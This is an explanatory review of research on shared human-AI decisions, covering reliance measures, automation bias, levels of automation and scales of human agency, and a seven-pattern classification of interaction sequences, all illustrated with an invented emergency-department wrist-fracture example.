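# Interaction patterns in human-AI decision making and how collaborative they are in practice

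## How a person and an AI system can share a decision

Research on human-AI decision making studies decisions that a person and an AI system make together. A doctor reads a scan alongside a computer's assessment, a lender sees a predicted risk of default before deciding on a loan, and a judge sees a risk score before deciding whether to release a defendant. Usually the AI system recommends and the person decides. In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) say this arrangement is popular because it keeps a human in control and because it may produce synergy, meaning that the pair does better than either would alone.

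A person and an AI system share a decision task, in which someone must settle on one outcome for a case. *Human-AI collaboration is not very collaborative yet* (Gomez et al., 2025) describes this as a task in which someone considers evidence and then chooses among distinct options, usually with consequences. The paper excludes experiments in which people only guess what the AI will answer or only rate its advice, because nobody in those experiments decides a case.

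Most of what follows uses one invented example. A clinician in an emergency department must decide whether an X-ray of a patient's wrist shows a fracture. If she decides that it does, she puts the wrist in a cast; if not, she sends the patient home. An AI system trained on earlier scans processes the same image and returns "fracture, 85%", an answer with a confidence value. The confidence value is the system's estimate of the probability that its answer is right, and this estimate can be wrong. If the values are accurate, about 85 of every 100 scans marked "fracture, 85%" show a fracture.

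Woolley, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Defining and Categorising Human-AI Interactions in Clinical Trials*, set perception of the AI's output as the minimum for an interaction. A clinician who notices the AI's answer and dismisses it has interacted with the AI, since dismissal is a response, but one who never notices the answer on her screen probably has not.

### Four questions about any arrangement

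There are four questions to answer about how a person and an AI system share a decision, and each needs its own answer. People often combine them into the single question of who is in charge.

The clinician has the image and can ask the patient where it hurts and how he fell, while the AI system may have only the image. The system might return a diagnosis alone, a diagnosis with a confidence value, or a diagnosis with the suspicious area of bone highlighted. Or it might supply only a related quantity, such as an estimate of bone density, which the clinician must then interpret.

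Shared decisions also differ in when the AI's answer appears. A clinician may see the answer together with the scan, only after recording her own reading, or only when she asks for it. The information on the screen can be identical in all three cases, but they differ in whether she can form her own view before seeing the AI's answer.

Systems also differ in who may change whose answer. The clinician can nearly always revise her own reading after seeing the AI's. Some interfaces also let her correct the AI system, for instance by marking a line on the bone as an old, healed break and having the system recompute its answer. Gomez and colleagues point out that in some systems such a correction produces a new answer at once, while in others it is stored as feedback for improving the model later and doesn't help the current patient.

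The last thing to settle is who has the final say. In the example, the clinician does. But a hospital could let the software clear every scan on which it rates a fracture as very unlikely, and send her only the rest. She would then have the final say only on the scans the software sends her.

A clinician can have the final say while seeing almost none of the information behind a decision, or see all of it without being able to change the outcome. Research on advice has long had terms for part of this. In what psychologists call the judge-advisor system, the "judge" makes the final decision and is responsible for it, and the "advisor" supplies advice (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023, *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*). Guo and colleagues divide the roles further, into a human recommender, an AI recommender and a decision-maker who chooses between their recommendations. A clinician who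 reads a scan and then chooses between her reading and the AI's fills two of these roles, and she may read scans well but be poor at choosing between the readings.

### Reliance, and how it goes wrong

Schemmer and colleagues distinguish reliance, which is a behaviour, from trust, which is an attitude, because either can occur without the other. The clinician relies on the AI when she acts on its answer. She may distrust the system in general and still judge that following it is the best option tonight, or trust it in general and reject its answer about this wrist.

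Over-reliance is following the AI when it is wrong, and under-reliance is rejecting it when it is right. For example, the clinician over-relies if she follows the AI's answer of "fracture" and orders a cast for an intact wrist. An override is any decision against the AI's recommendation, whether or not the decision is good. Overriding a right answer is under-reliance, but the clinician is there to override wrong ones. If the system supplies only a bone density estimate, she may ignore it, but she can't override it because it isn't a recommendation.

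These definitions run into a difficulty once we consider the clinician's own first reading. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) lists the eight possible combinations of first reading, AI answer and final decision, and shows that researchers name them differently. The table below follows two of the vocabularies the paper compares and adds invented counts for 200 scans.

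| First reading | AI answer | Final decision | Scans (invented) | Name if only the AI's answer and the final decision count | Name if the first reading counts too |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | 100 | Appropriate reliance | None |
| Right | Right | Wrong | 0 | Under-reliance | None |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 15 | Appropriate reliance | Correct self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 5 | Over-reliance | Incorrect AI reliance |
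| Wrong | Right | Right | 10 | Appropriate reliance | Correct AI reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 30 | Under-reliance | Incorrect self-reliance |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | 0 | Appropriate reliance | None |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 40 | Over-reliance | None |

The last column comes from Schemmer and colleagues, who exclude all cases where the first reading and the AI's answer agree. If both are "fracture" and the clinician orders a cast, no one can tell whether she relied on the AI or on herself. They also argue that the first reading matters ethically, because it shows whether the AI led a competent clinician to abandon a correct diagnosis or she would have been wrong anyway. Both outcomes have the same name in the fifth column.

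They compute two rates from the cases of disagreement. Relative AI reliance is how often the person switches to the AI's answer when their first reading is wrong and the AI is right. Here that is 10 out of 40 cases, or 25%. Relative self-reliance is how often the person keeps their first reading when it is right and the AI is wrong. Here that is 15 out of 20 cases, or 75%. This clinician usually keeps the first reading, which avoids most of the AI's errors but also misses most of its corrections.

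Guo and colleagues object to the simpler definition for a different reason, which the same counts illustrate. The AI alone is right on 140 of the 200 scans. The clinician is right on 120 alone and 125 with the AI's help. Since she still does worse than the AI, she seems to follow it too little. But under the simpler definition, 45 of her errors are over-reliance and only 30 are under-reliance, so she seems to follow it too much. She and the AI each misread most of those 45 scans, so whether she followed it was not really the issue.

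Their alternative is to treat reliance as a rate, defined only where the two recommendations differ:

reliance level = probability (final decision = AI's answer, given that the AI's answer ≠ the person's own)

In the example, the clinician and the AI disagree on 60 scans, and the clinician follows the AI on 15 of them, a reliance level of 25%. The framework compares this with the reliance level of a perfectly rational decision-maker who has the same information. If nothing on the screen distinguishes the scans the AI gets wrong, that decision-maker would follow the AI in every disagreement, because the AI is right in 40 of the 60 cases. By this standard the clinician under-relies, which resolves the contradiction. The framework also separates two ways of losing accuracy that a simple tally combines: following the AI too often or too seldom overall, and following it on the wrong scans.

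All this depends on the clinician having her own view. Guo and colleagues explicitly assume that she does, and say reliance is hard to conceive of otherwise.

Automation bias is a tendency, whereas over-reliance is an error on a particular case. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, an article on hiring software, quotes the formal definition by Mosier and colleagues, in which people use automated cues as a substitute for looking carefully. This leads to two kinds of error. In an error of commission, the AI marks a fracture and the clinician orders a cast, though a careful look at the image would have shown her that the bone was intact. In an error of omission, the AI flags nothing and she misses a hairline crack because nothing prompted her to look for it. According to *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, the mechanism in clinicians is that they stop looking for confirming evidence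 and perhaps transfer responsibility for the decision to the machine.

Not every case of over-reliance comes from automation bias. A clinician can study a scan carefully, weigh the AI's answer against her own and still accept a wrong answer. The distinction has some legal significance because automation bias is the only psychological bias that the European Union's AI Act names. According to *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025), Article 14(4)(b) requires providers of high-risk systems to enable human overseers to remain aware of it.

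### The human in the loop

Laws and policies often use the phrase "human in the loop" to call for human control. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) defines this human as "an individual involved in a single, particular algorithmic decision". The clinician who rules on each wrist scan fits the definition. If the software issued its own reports while she monitored them and stepped in when something looked wrong, she would be "on the loop". If the reports went straight to the ward with nobody monitoring them, the arrangement would be "off the loop".

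Crootof and colleagues adopt the definition because regulators think in these terms, but they also call it problematic. It draws attention to the person at the end of the process and away from everyone else who shapes the result, such as whoever chose the probability above which a scan counts as a fracture. It also doesn't specify the person's role. Their list of possible roles includes correcting errors, carrying accountability and adding friction to the process. A clinician is in the loop whether their job is to catch the AI's mistakes or to be answerable for the outcome, but the first job requires time and a clear view of the image, and a clinician doing the second may get neither.

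*Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) similarly criticises UK and EU legal frameworks for concentrating on certain set-ups, even though different set-ups fail in different ways and many of the failures are outside the human's control. The human can then become a scapegoat, blamed for an error that the design gave her little chance of catching.

### The pattern offered and the pattern used

An interaction pattern is a recurring sequence of actions that a person and an AI system take to reach a decision. What people do in practice can differ from the sequence that an interface allows.

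Suppose the hospital's software shows the scan, the AI's answer and two buttons, "accept" and "reject". One clinician examines the bone, compares what she finds with the AI's answer and presses "accept". A colleague at the end of a long shift reads the word "fracture" and presses "accept" without looking at the image. Both were free to refuse the AI's answer, but only the first clinician used it as advice. The second in effect delegated the decision, because the AI alone determined the outcome. The hospital's log may hold the same entry for both. A high acceptance rate doesn't distinguish the two either, since careful clinicians working with an accurate system would also accept most of its answers.

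Laux and Ruschemeier see the particular danger of automation bias where an institution's procedures assume that a human decides but a machine steers the decision. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, writes in a checklist on human intervention that the effectiveness of oversight depends significantly on how organisations design it and carry it out (EDPS, 2026).

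Other arrangements can fail in the same way. If an interface requires a first reading before it shows the AI's answer, a hurried clinician may enter "no fracture" every time just to get to the next screen. If the answer appears only on request, she may request it for each patient before she has looked at anything. Even people who record an honest first reading may not think the case through again when the AI disagrees, though Gomez and colleagues treat this as an open question.

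### Why the arrangements need names

Two hospitals might test the fracture software in different ways. The first shows clinicians the AI's answer together with the scan, while the second requires them to record their own reading before they see the answer. Both publish a figure for "accuracy with AI assistance". If a reviewer averages the two figures, the result describes neither hospital, because the clinicians worked under different conditions and had different opportunities for error. Only the second hospital can also report how often its clinicians changed their minds, because, as Raees and Papangelis note, a one-step procedure leaves no earlier decision to compare with the final one.

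Woolley and colleagues find that records of clinical trials differ in how they describe the human's involvement, which limits how well researchers can compare arrangements across trials. The same arrangement can also have several names. The first hospital's appears in the literature as both the "concurrent paradigm" and the "one-step workflow", so a search for one term can miss studies that use the other. Gomez and colleagues argue that without a shared vocabulary, it is difficult to compare approaches or combine findings, and that designers explore fewer alternatives as a result. They propose sorting the arrangements into seven patterns, whereas older schemes mostly sorted them by how much control each side has.

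## Classifications by how much control each side has

Many of the older schemes are scales, whose steps researchers call levels of automation. *A literature review on the levels of automation during the years* compares such scales going back to the end of the 1950s. The best known comes from Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), which reviewed how an operator on the surface could control an undersea vehicle and its mechanical arms with a computer's help. Its ten levels range from a computer that gives no help to one that ignores the operator.

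### Ten levels of automation

Later work often quotes the levels in the form that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, gave them, which differs slightly from the wording of 1978. In outline:

1. The computer gives no help, and the person decides and acts alone.
2. The computer offers a complete set of alternatives.
3. It narrows the alternatives to a few.
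4. It suggests one.
5. It carries out its suggestion if the person approves.
6. It gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts.
7. It acts, then always informs the person.
8. It acts, and informs the person only if asked.
9. It acts, and informs the person only if it decides to.
10. It decides everything and acts, ignoring the person.

The wrist software from the earlier example could operate at several of these levels. At level 4, it returns "fracture, 85%" and nothing happens until the clinician decides. At level 6, with the same answer, it books the patient in for a cast after ten minutes unless the clinician cancels. At level 7, it discharges a patient whose scan it rates as clear, then adds a note to the clinician's list.

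The step from level 5 to level 6 changes what happens when the person does nothing. Suppose another patient calls the clinician away. At level 5 the first patient waits for her to come back, while at level 6 he gets a cast that she never approved. The step from level 8 to level 9 only changes who decides whether she is notified. The numbers therefore rank the levels but are a poor guide to how much they differ.

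The kind of difference between levels also changes along the scale. Levels 2 to 4 differ in how many options the computer suggests, levels 5 and 6 in whether silence counts as consent, and levels 7 to 10 mostly in what the person learns afterwards. In the wrist example, levels 2 and 3 hardly apply, because there are only two possible answers and the clinician knows both. They would matter more if she were choosing among a dozen treatments.

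Sheridan and Verplank also distinguished sharing control from trading it, a difference the level numbers do not show. A person and a computer share control when they work on the same task at the same time, and they trade control when one hands the task over to the other. The wrist software and the clinician share control if it sharpens the image while she reads it, and they trade control if it reads the night's scans alone and she takes over in the morning. A computer that shares a task can make the work easier or extend what the person could do unaided, whereas one that takes over a task replaces the person while it has control.

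### Four stages, each with its own level

A single number is hard to assign to a system that does a lot of one kind of work and none of another. Parasuraman and colleagues therefore divided a system's work into four stages, each with its own level of automation: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision, and acting on it. The ten-level list mainly describes the third stage. Its title in a reprint by MITRE, a US research organisation, reflects this: "Levels of Automation of Decision and Action Selection".

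One version of the wrist software positions the X-ray machine, takes the image, measures bone density and highlights irregular edges, but gives no diagnosis. Its automation is high for acquiring and analysing information and at the lowest level for deciding and acting. Another version leaves the imaging and diagnosis to the clinician. Once she signs off a diagnosis of fracture, it orders the cast, books the follow-up and writes to the patient's family doctor. Its automation is low for the first three stages and high for the last. The label "partly automated" fits both versions but gives very little information about the clinician's work.

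Parasuraman and colleagues meant the four stages to help designers choose what to automate and how far. They observe that automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it, and can add the work of coordinating with the machine. They would therefore judge a proposed design first by its effects on the person: mental workload, awareness of the situation, complacency and loss of skill. For example, automating the diagnosis might save the clinician time tonight but leave her worse at reading wrist images in two years. They would then consider how reliable the automation is and how much harm a wrong action could do.

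Researchers disagree about how well such models predict behaviour outside the laboratory. Jamieson and Skraaning, who study how people work with technical systems, agree with Kaber that models based on stages of human information processing may not describe what operators do in complex systems. They write that the result is a frustrating gap between prediction and observation. They want research to move from constrained, artificial situations to the problems that designers of real operating environments face. The stages can still describe how a system divides work, but a designer can't assume that a given profile will produce a given level of complacency.

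The stages also don't specify who may approve or stop an action. Zheng, Pan and Lan (2026), in *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science*, treat this as separate from who does the work. They discuss research teams that include AI agents, which are AI systems that plan and carry out steps towards a goal. An agent acting as a critic may find a fault in an experiment without having the authority to halt it. The paper also distinguishes formal authority from influence, since whoever selects the evidence that others see can shape a decision without any right to approve it. For example, if software shows the clinician only the one image out of four that it flagged as suspicious, it influences the diagnosis even if she signs every one.

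### Scales built around the person

The early scales describe the computer's side in detail and leave the person with whatever remains. Two recent scales start from the person instead.

Yijia Shao and others introduced the Human Agency Scale in a 2025 study of which tasks US workers want AI agents to take over. *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) restates the scale's five levels. The AI acts alone at H1 and needs minimal human input at H2. H3 is an equal partnership. The person leads with the AI's assistance at H4 and has complete control at H5. The 2025 study covered 844 tasks in 104 occupations. Workers most often preferred an equal partnership, and for nearly half of the tasks they wanted more human agency than experts thought technically necessary.

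Shao and colleagues group H1 and H2 as automation and H3 to H5 as augmentation. They use "augmentation" to describe how involved the person is. Elsewhere the word often means that the person does better with the AI than alone, which a rating of H4 doesn't establish. A clinician can lead throughout and still make more mistakes than she would have without the software.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) orders agents by the role left to the user. An operator directs the agent throughout. A collaborator plans and works alongside the agent, and either can take over parts of the task. A consultant advises the agent when asked, but the agent leads. The agent contacts an approver only when it is stuck or about to do something risky. An observer watches the agent and can shut it down. The paper treats autonomy as a design choice separate from the agent's capability,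 so a hospital could keep clinicians as operators even if its wrist software is very capable.

| Scale | What it orders | One end | Other end | Where partnership falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten levels of automation | How far the computer goes in choosing and carrying out an action, and what it tells the person | Level 1: the person decides and acts alone | Level 10: the computer acts and ignores the person | No level for it |
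| Four stages | How much the computer does, rated separately for acquiring information, analysing it, deciding and acting | Low at every stage | High at every stage | No level for it |
| Human Agency Scale | How much the person contributes to and controls the task | H1: the AI alone | H5: the person alone | H3, the middle step |
| User roles | What the user does while an agent works | Operator | Observer | The collaborator, one step from the operator |

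The two newer scales both include partnership, but at different points. On both scales, a system that moves from partnership towards full automation also becomes less collaborative. This follows from how the scales are built and may not reflect how people and AI systems behave.

### Whether more automation means less collaboration

According to Zheng and colleagues, the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman disputes the assumption, arguing that high computer automation can coexist with high human control. For instance, wrist software could take every measurement and draft the whole report, while the clinician chooses what it measures and can change any line.

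Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026), in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, tested whether people's preferences fall on a single scale. Between April and July 2026, they surveyed 289 US adults who had used AI before. They recruited first through their own contacts and then through Prolific, which pays people to take part in research. The survey described 45 tasks that an AI agent might do, five in each of nine areas of life, including travel, personal finance and mental health. Each respondent rated one randomly chosen task from each area, which gave 2,601 ratings.

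For each task, respondents said how much of it they would want an AI system to do if it could do all of it, from "none" to "the entire amount". They also said how far the AI should take the lead if a human-AI team did the task, and how much the person and AI would need to collaborate. The researchers then fitted a regression that accounted for each person having answered nine times and controlled for factors including trust in the AI, privacy concerns, expected savings, the area of life and the respondent's background.

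People who wanted the AI to lead wanted more automation. Each additional point for AI leadership went with an increase of 0.20 points in desired automation, on a scale from 0 to 4. The corresponding figure for collaboration was 0.01, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.03 to 0.05. If automation and collaboration were opposite ends of one scale, the collaboration figure should be clearly negative. A second model, which treated the answers as ordered categories rather than numbers, gave the same pattern.

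The averages for the nine areas only partly fit the single line. Respondents wanted the least automation in mental health and thought collaboration mattered most there, as the line would predict. But learning new skills ranked third for desired automation and was also among the areas rated highest for collaboration.

The regression has three limitations. Wheeler and colleagues call their measure "desired collaboration", but the question asked how much collaboration the task needed, and someone can believe that a task needs close cooperation without wanting it to. The model also holds trust and AI leadership constant, which may hide part of a real trade-off. Finally, it estimates an average across all nine areas, so a trade-off in one area might not show up.

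Respondents gave more mixed answers in their own words. Those who wanted at least a little automation also described how the AI should do the task, and one researcher coded the 2,156 usable answers. About 66% asked the AI to help or work alongside them, 48% asked it to do the task itself, and 26% asked for both. By these figures, answers that asked the AI to do the task itself were less likely than the rest to ask for collaborative help (53% compared with 78%).

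Wheeler and colleagues interpret the answers as a preference for "bounded autonomy", in which the AI does much of the work and the person keeps authority over the decisions that matter. One respondent wanted an agent to find appointment times but to "ask for my approval before confirming any appointment". But only 8.8% of the answers explicitly reserved a review, an approval or the final say for the person, so the evidence for this preference is weaker than the label suggests. The respondents were also imagining agents rather than using them, and 88% described themselves as at least moderately knowledgeable about AI.

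The survey's more lasting contribution is probably its vocabulary, which separates execution (how much of the task the AI performs), collaboration (how much the person stays involved) and leadership (how much the AI directs the work). Wheeler and colleagues added authority, which is whether important actions remain subject to human approval, review or override, because of the written answers. Wrist software that does all the measuring and drafting could score high on execution but low on leadership, because the clinician decides what to examine next. Collaboration would depend on whether she is involved at every step or only checks the result at the end. In either case, the hospital could keep authority with her by requiring her signature.

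### Autonomy and initiative

Weiss (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration*, reaches a similar conclusion by reasoning about design. He identifies four patterns by combining high and low values of two dimensions, autonomy and initiative. Autonomy is how independently the AI operates and how large a task it gets. Initiative is whether it waits for the person or starts on its own.

In instruction, the software has low autonomy and low initiative. The clinician asks it to measure a gap in the bone, looks at the result and asks a better question. In delegation, autonomy is high but initiative is low. She starts the software on a batch of old scans, and it sorts them without her. In assistance, autonomy is low and initiative is high. The software follows her report as she types and, without being asked, points out a line on the image that she hasn't mentioned. In co-creation, both are high. In Weiss's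 example, AI agents propose themes for a set of texts, the researcher revises them, and the agents continue from the revised version.

Instruction and assistance make different demands on the clinician, though they would be hard to tell apart on a scale of autonomy alone, since the AI has only a small task in each. She must know what to ask when she instructs the AI, and deal with interruptions when it assists her. She may also come to rely on the interruptions and take their absence as a sign that she has missed nothing.

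Of the four, co-creation departs furthest from the single line. It gives the AI the most autonomy, yet Weiss also describes the AI there as a partner. On the user-role scale, by contrast, the collaborator is only one step from full human direction. The disagreement is partly about words, because an agent can work independently for an hour and still bring its results back for revision, which a computer at level 10 never does.

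Weiss offers these patterns as design advice and reports no data on how people use them. He assumes that the user is an expert who can judge the AI's output and has already decided to use it, so the patterns do not directly apply to novices. He expects people to move between patterns, usually beginning with instruction and delegating once they understand a task well enough to specify it. When people delegate, they lose track of how the AI produced its output, so he recommends that they check a selection of the results and take back control when the results look wrong.

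### Two systems at the same level

Two versions of the wrist software could both be at level 4. The first shows the scan with "fracture, 85%", and the clinician accepts or rejects the answer. In the second, the clinician first records her own reading, "no fracture". The software then shows its answer and highlights the line on the bone that led to it. She marks the line as an old, healed break, the software recomputes its answer as "fracture, 30%", and she sends the patient home.

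In both versions the computer suggests one answer and the clinician decides, so the ten levels don't distinguish them. The four stages barely distinguish them either, because both systems analyse the image and propose a diagnosis but don't act on it. On the Human Agency Scale, both would probably be H4, a step so broad that it covered 72% of the chatbot conversations Shao and colleagues analysed. But only the second clinician formed a view before seeing the AI's answer, and only she could change that answer with something she knew about the patient.

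The level can also change while the exchange stays the same. Suppose the hospital adds a timer to the second version, so that the software acts on its latest answer unless the clinician objects within ten minutes. The system moves up to level 6, although she and the software exchange the same information as before. Holter and El-Assady (2024), in *Deconstructing Human-AI Collaboration*, accordingly treat agency and interaction as separate aspects of a system, with adaptation as a third. They built their scheme from a literature survey and refined it in interviews with nine researchers, arguing that existing models no longer captured the complexity of these systems.

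Control scales are still useful for showing what a system may do without anyone's agreement. For example, a hospital can use one to set a rule that software may file images at level 7 but may never order a cast above level 5. Zheng and colleagues recommend a similar approach for research, in which teams might delegate routine, reversible actions broadly and require stronger authorisation for those that are costly or hard to undo. Such a rule is easy to state and check, and it can apply to a submarine's robotic arm as well as to software that reads wrist scans. But it doesn't settle whether clinicians should see the AI's answer before or after they read the scan themselves. For that, the hospital needs a description of who does what and in which order.

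## Seven patterns defined by who does what, and when

The review *Human-AI collaboration is not very collaborative yet* breaks each exchange between a person and an AI system into single actions, then groups the sequences that recur. Some older schemes also considered the order of actions but made fewer distinctions. An earlier version of the review, *Designing AI Support for Human Involvement in AI-assisted Decision Making* (Gomez, Cho and colleagues, 2024), mentions one with two workflows, in which the AI's advice comes either with the problem or after the person's own judgement. Another, from a survey of experiments on trust, has four workflows, which differ mainly in how the person receives the recommendation. Schemes based on when advice appears leave out exchanges in which the person corrects the AI or the AI asks questions.

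### Eight building blocks

Each building block pairs an action with its output. Gomez and colleagues adapted the idea from design patterns for human-robot interaction and a classification of interactive explanations.

| Block | What happens | Who usually does it | In the wrist example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict – outcome | One party produces an answer to the decision task | Either | The software returns "fracture" |
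| Decide – outcome | Someone weighs the help received against the case and settles the outcome | Person | The clinician orders a cast |
| Provide – options | One party answers a different but related question | AI | The software estimates bone density |
| Display – information | One party shows evidence for an answer, such as an explanation or a confidence value | AI | The software adds "85%" or highlights a line on the bone |
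| Request – outcome or information | One party asks the other for an answer or for information | Either | The clinician presses "show the AI's answer" |
| Collect – inputs | One party gathers facts about the case and gives them to the other | Person | The clinician enters where the patient hurts |
| Modify – outcome or information | One party changes what the other produced | Person | The clinician marks the line as an old, healed break |
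| Delegate – decision | One party keeps responsibility for the case or passes it on | Either | The software passes an unclear scan to the clinician |

A ninth label, "other", covers any action that fits none of these.

The AI output "fracture, 85%" consists of two blocks, an answer ("fracture") and information about that answer ("85%"). The clinician's "no fracture" is a prediction block if she enters it before she sees the AI's answer, and a decision block if she enters it afterwards and the patient goes home.

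By definition, a person who "decides" combines the AI's help with what she knows about the case. A researcher who knows only the interface can't tell whether she does this, and would record "decide" even for a tired clinician who never looked at the image.

The seven patterns are sequences of these blocks:

| Pattern | Sequence |
|---|---|
| AI-first assistance | AI predicts, and may display information → person decides |
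| AI-follow assistance | Person predicts → AI predicts, and may display information → person decides |
| Secondary assistance | AI provides options → person decides |
| Request-driven assistance | Person requests → AI predicts or displays information → person decides |
| AI-guided dialogue | AI requests information → person collects inputs (both steps repeat) → AI predicts → person decides |
| User-guided adjustment | AI predicts or displays information → person modifies it → AI may predict again (the cycle can repeat) → person decides |
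| Delegation | One party delegates the case or keeps it → whoever has the case predicts the outcome |

### Whether the AI gives an answer, and when

In AI-first assistance, the clinician sees the scan and the AI's answer, "fracture, 85%", on the same screen when she opens the case. She can use the answer or disregard it. Gomez and colleagues classify a study by Rastogi and colleagues (2022) as this pattern. In that study, an AI system predicted from a student's record whether the student would pass or fail, and gave a confidence value. Participants saw the record and the prediction together before they decided.

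AI-follow assistance adds one block at the start, in which the user makes a prediction before seeing the AI's. The clinician enters "no fracture", the software then shows "fracture, 85%", and she keeps her reading or changes it. In one of the reviewed studies, participants predicted how speed dates would turn out, saw the AI's prediction and then predicted again. A clinician using AI-first software might also study the bone first, but the interface doesn't require her to.

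In secondary assistance, the software supplies a bone density estimate but no diagnosis, and the clinician has to work out what the estimate implies about a fracture. AI-first assistance with an explanation also puts extra information on the screen, but the explanation supports an answer the software has already given. Gomez and colleagues keep the patterns separate because people may respond differently to an answer than to information they must interpret. Their example of secondary assistance is a study of lending between individuals by Dikmen and Burns (2022), in which the AI system estimated risk from a borrower's profile and the participant decided whether to invest.

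Whether an output counts as an answer depends on how the decision task is worded. "Fracture, 85%" is an answer if the task is to decide whether a wrist is broken. For a surgeon deciding whether to operate, the same output is secondary assistance, because a broken wrist does not always need surgery.

One of the review's examples is close to this boundary. In a study by Du and colleagues (2022), healthcare professionals assessed the risk of gestational diabetes, a form of diabetes that begins in pregnancy. The AI system labelled each patient's risk "low" or "high" and added an explanation. Gomez and colleagues class this as secondary assistance, but a professional predicting the disease could easily read "high" as a prediction that the patient will develop it.

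The wording of a task also affects how closely an experiment resembles a real decision. Of the six legal tasks that Gomez and colleagues list, four asked participants to predict whether a defendant would reoffend, so software that predicts this risk would give them the answer. A judge deciding whether to release someone must also weigh other things, so the same software would give the judge secondary assistance. The results of an experiment on AI-first assistance may therefore apply less to courtrooms than its subject suggests.

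### Who asks, and who corrects

In request-driven assistance, the AI gives its answer only when the user asks for it. A clinician, for example, sees the scan and can press a button to get the AI's answer. Similarly, in a study by Tolmeijer and colleagues (2021), people looking for a house that met certain requirements could search themselves or ask an AI system to suggest one.

Request-driven assistance resembles AI-follow assistance because both give the clinician a chance to think before she sees an answer. Gomez and colleagues connect this chance to cognitive forcing, a family of techniques that prompt people to deliberate. But with request-driven software, she can click to see the answer without first giving her own reading, which AI-follow software requires.

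People requested an answer from the AI in 14 of the reviewed sequences, but they could have completed the task without one in only three. In the other 11, the request was a required step in the procedure. Some systems show the answer automatically and provide the explanation only on request, so a clinician controls how much she learns about the AI's reasoning but not whether she sees its conclusion.

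In AI-guided dialogue, the software asks the questions. It might ask the clinician where the wrist hurts, how the patient fell and whether he can move his thumb, and only then return "fracture, 85%". Most of the reviewed examples used a chatbot, but an earlier study by Gomez, Unberath and Huang (2023) did not. Their system helped people identify birds. It asked about the bird's features and suggested what each might be. The user considered the suggestions and decided on each feature, and the system then proposed a category for the user to verify.

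In request-driven assistance the clinician asks the software for an answer, whereas in AI-guided dialogue the software asks the clinician questions, so the dialogue can bring in facts that the image doesn't contain. Gomez and colleagues add that the dialogue should let people recognise how their inputs influence the AI's answer. They describe an exchange that goes back and forth until the system has the information it needs, so a long form that the clinician fills in once would probably not count as AI-guided dialogue.

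In user-guided adjustment, the clinician also supplies information, but she chooses what to supply and usually does so after the AI has produced something to correct. For example, when she marks the old break, the software lowers its answer from 85% to 30%. If she overrode the AI instead, its answer would stay at 85%, whereas she may agree with the adjusted answer.

Gomez and colleagues cite a study by Liu and colleagues (2021) in which participants could change the facts about a defendant and see how the prediction of reoffending changed. The participants were exploring the model and had no error to correct. Someone who changes a defendant's age from 20 to 40, for example, learns how much weight the model gives to age. This counts as user-guided adjustment, as does the clinician marking an old break, but only the clinician adds new information about the case.

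### Who takes the case

In the building block for delegation, one party decides whether to keep a case or pass it on. This is more precise than Gomez and colleagues' introduction of delegation as an arrangement in which the person and the AI use their different strengths to get the best outcome. That goal does not distinguish delegation from the other patterns, since someone might adopt any of them for the same reason.

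The clinician might pass a batch of routine scans to the software, which issues the reports. Or the software might report the clear scans and pass her the rest. In a study by Maier and colleagues (2022), people could invest in particular stocks themselves or hand part of their money to an AI system to invest. The review classifies this as "blind" delegation, meaning that the person can't see the AI's answer or supervise it later.

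A person who requests assistance also chooses to involve the AI, but she still makes the decision after getting the answer. This may differ little from delegation. In the house search, for example, participants could check the suggested house against the requirements or submit it directly. The interface left the decision to them, but anyone who submitted a house unchecked had in effect delegated the decision to the AI.

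### Arrangements outside the seven

The review puts some sequences in a group called "Others". They use the same blocks but don't fit any of the seven patterns, for four different reasons.

Some studies involve tasks with more than one decision. Porat and colleagues (2019), for example, worked on a decision aid for stroke survivors who also have other illnesses. With a wrist injury, a clinician might have to decide whether the wrist is broken, then whether to operate, and then when to book a follow-up. Each decision has its own support and affects the next. A single pattern can describe the AI's role in one of these steps but not in all three.

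In some settings, the interaction is continuous. Van Berkel and colleagues (2022) studied AI support during colonoscopy, in which a doctor guides a camera through the bowel. The image keeps changing, and the software may flag something at any moment. Most of the seven patterns assume that the parties take turns, but it is hard to say who went first when a doctor and an AI system watch the same video. The doctor may also look at dozens of spots in one examination without formally deciding about any of them.

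A third agent can also complicate the sequence. Banas and colleagues (2022) examined how people respond when an AI system and a crowd of other users reach conflicting conclusions about whether a claim is true. In the hospital, the clinician might have both the AI's answer and a colleague's opinion, and her response to the AI would then depend partly on whether the colleague agreed with it.

Finally, Xiong and colleagues (2023) had the person and the AI answer separately, then used the average as the verdict. If a clinician puts the probability of a fracture at 40% and the software puts it at 85%, the average with equal weights is 62.5%. Both contribute to the result, but neither sees the other's answer. A formula replaces the "decide" block, and whoever chooses the weights sets in advance how much each opinion counts.

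### How the patterns combine

The seven patterns can overlap. The review applied them to 131 sequences, and its counts for the seven patterns add up to 160, so some sequences must have more than one label.

The patterns overlap because they are defined by different kinds of features. AI-first and AI-follow assistance differ in when the AI's answer appears. Secondary assistance is defined by what the AI supplies, user-guided adjustment by who may change whose answer, and delegation by who has responsibility for the case. One system can have features of all four kinds.

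In ten of the AI-first sequences, people also controlled when they received help by requesting it. The review defines AI-first assistance as showing the case and the AI's answer simultaneously, but a clinician who must press a button sees the scan first, if only for a second. Gomez and colleagues still count such systems as AI-first, apparently because the person may have no opportunity to form an independent assessment before the AI's answer arrives. In practice, then, assistance is AI-first when the procedure does not include a first judgement by the person, and the exact timing matters less. A request button may encourage such a judgement but does not require one.

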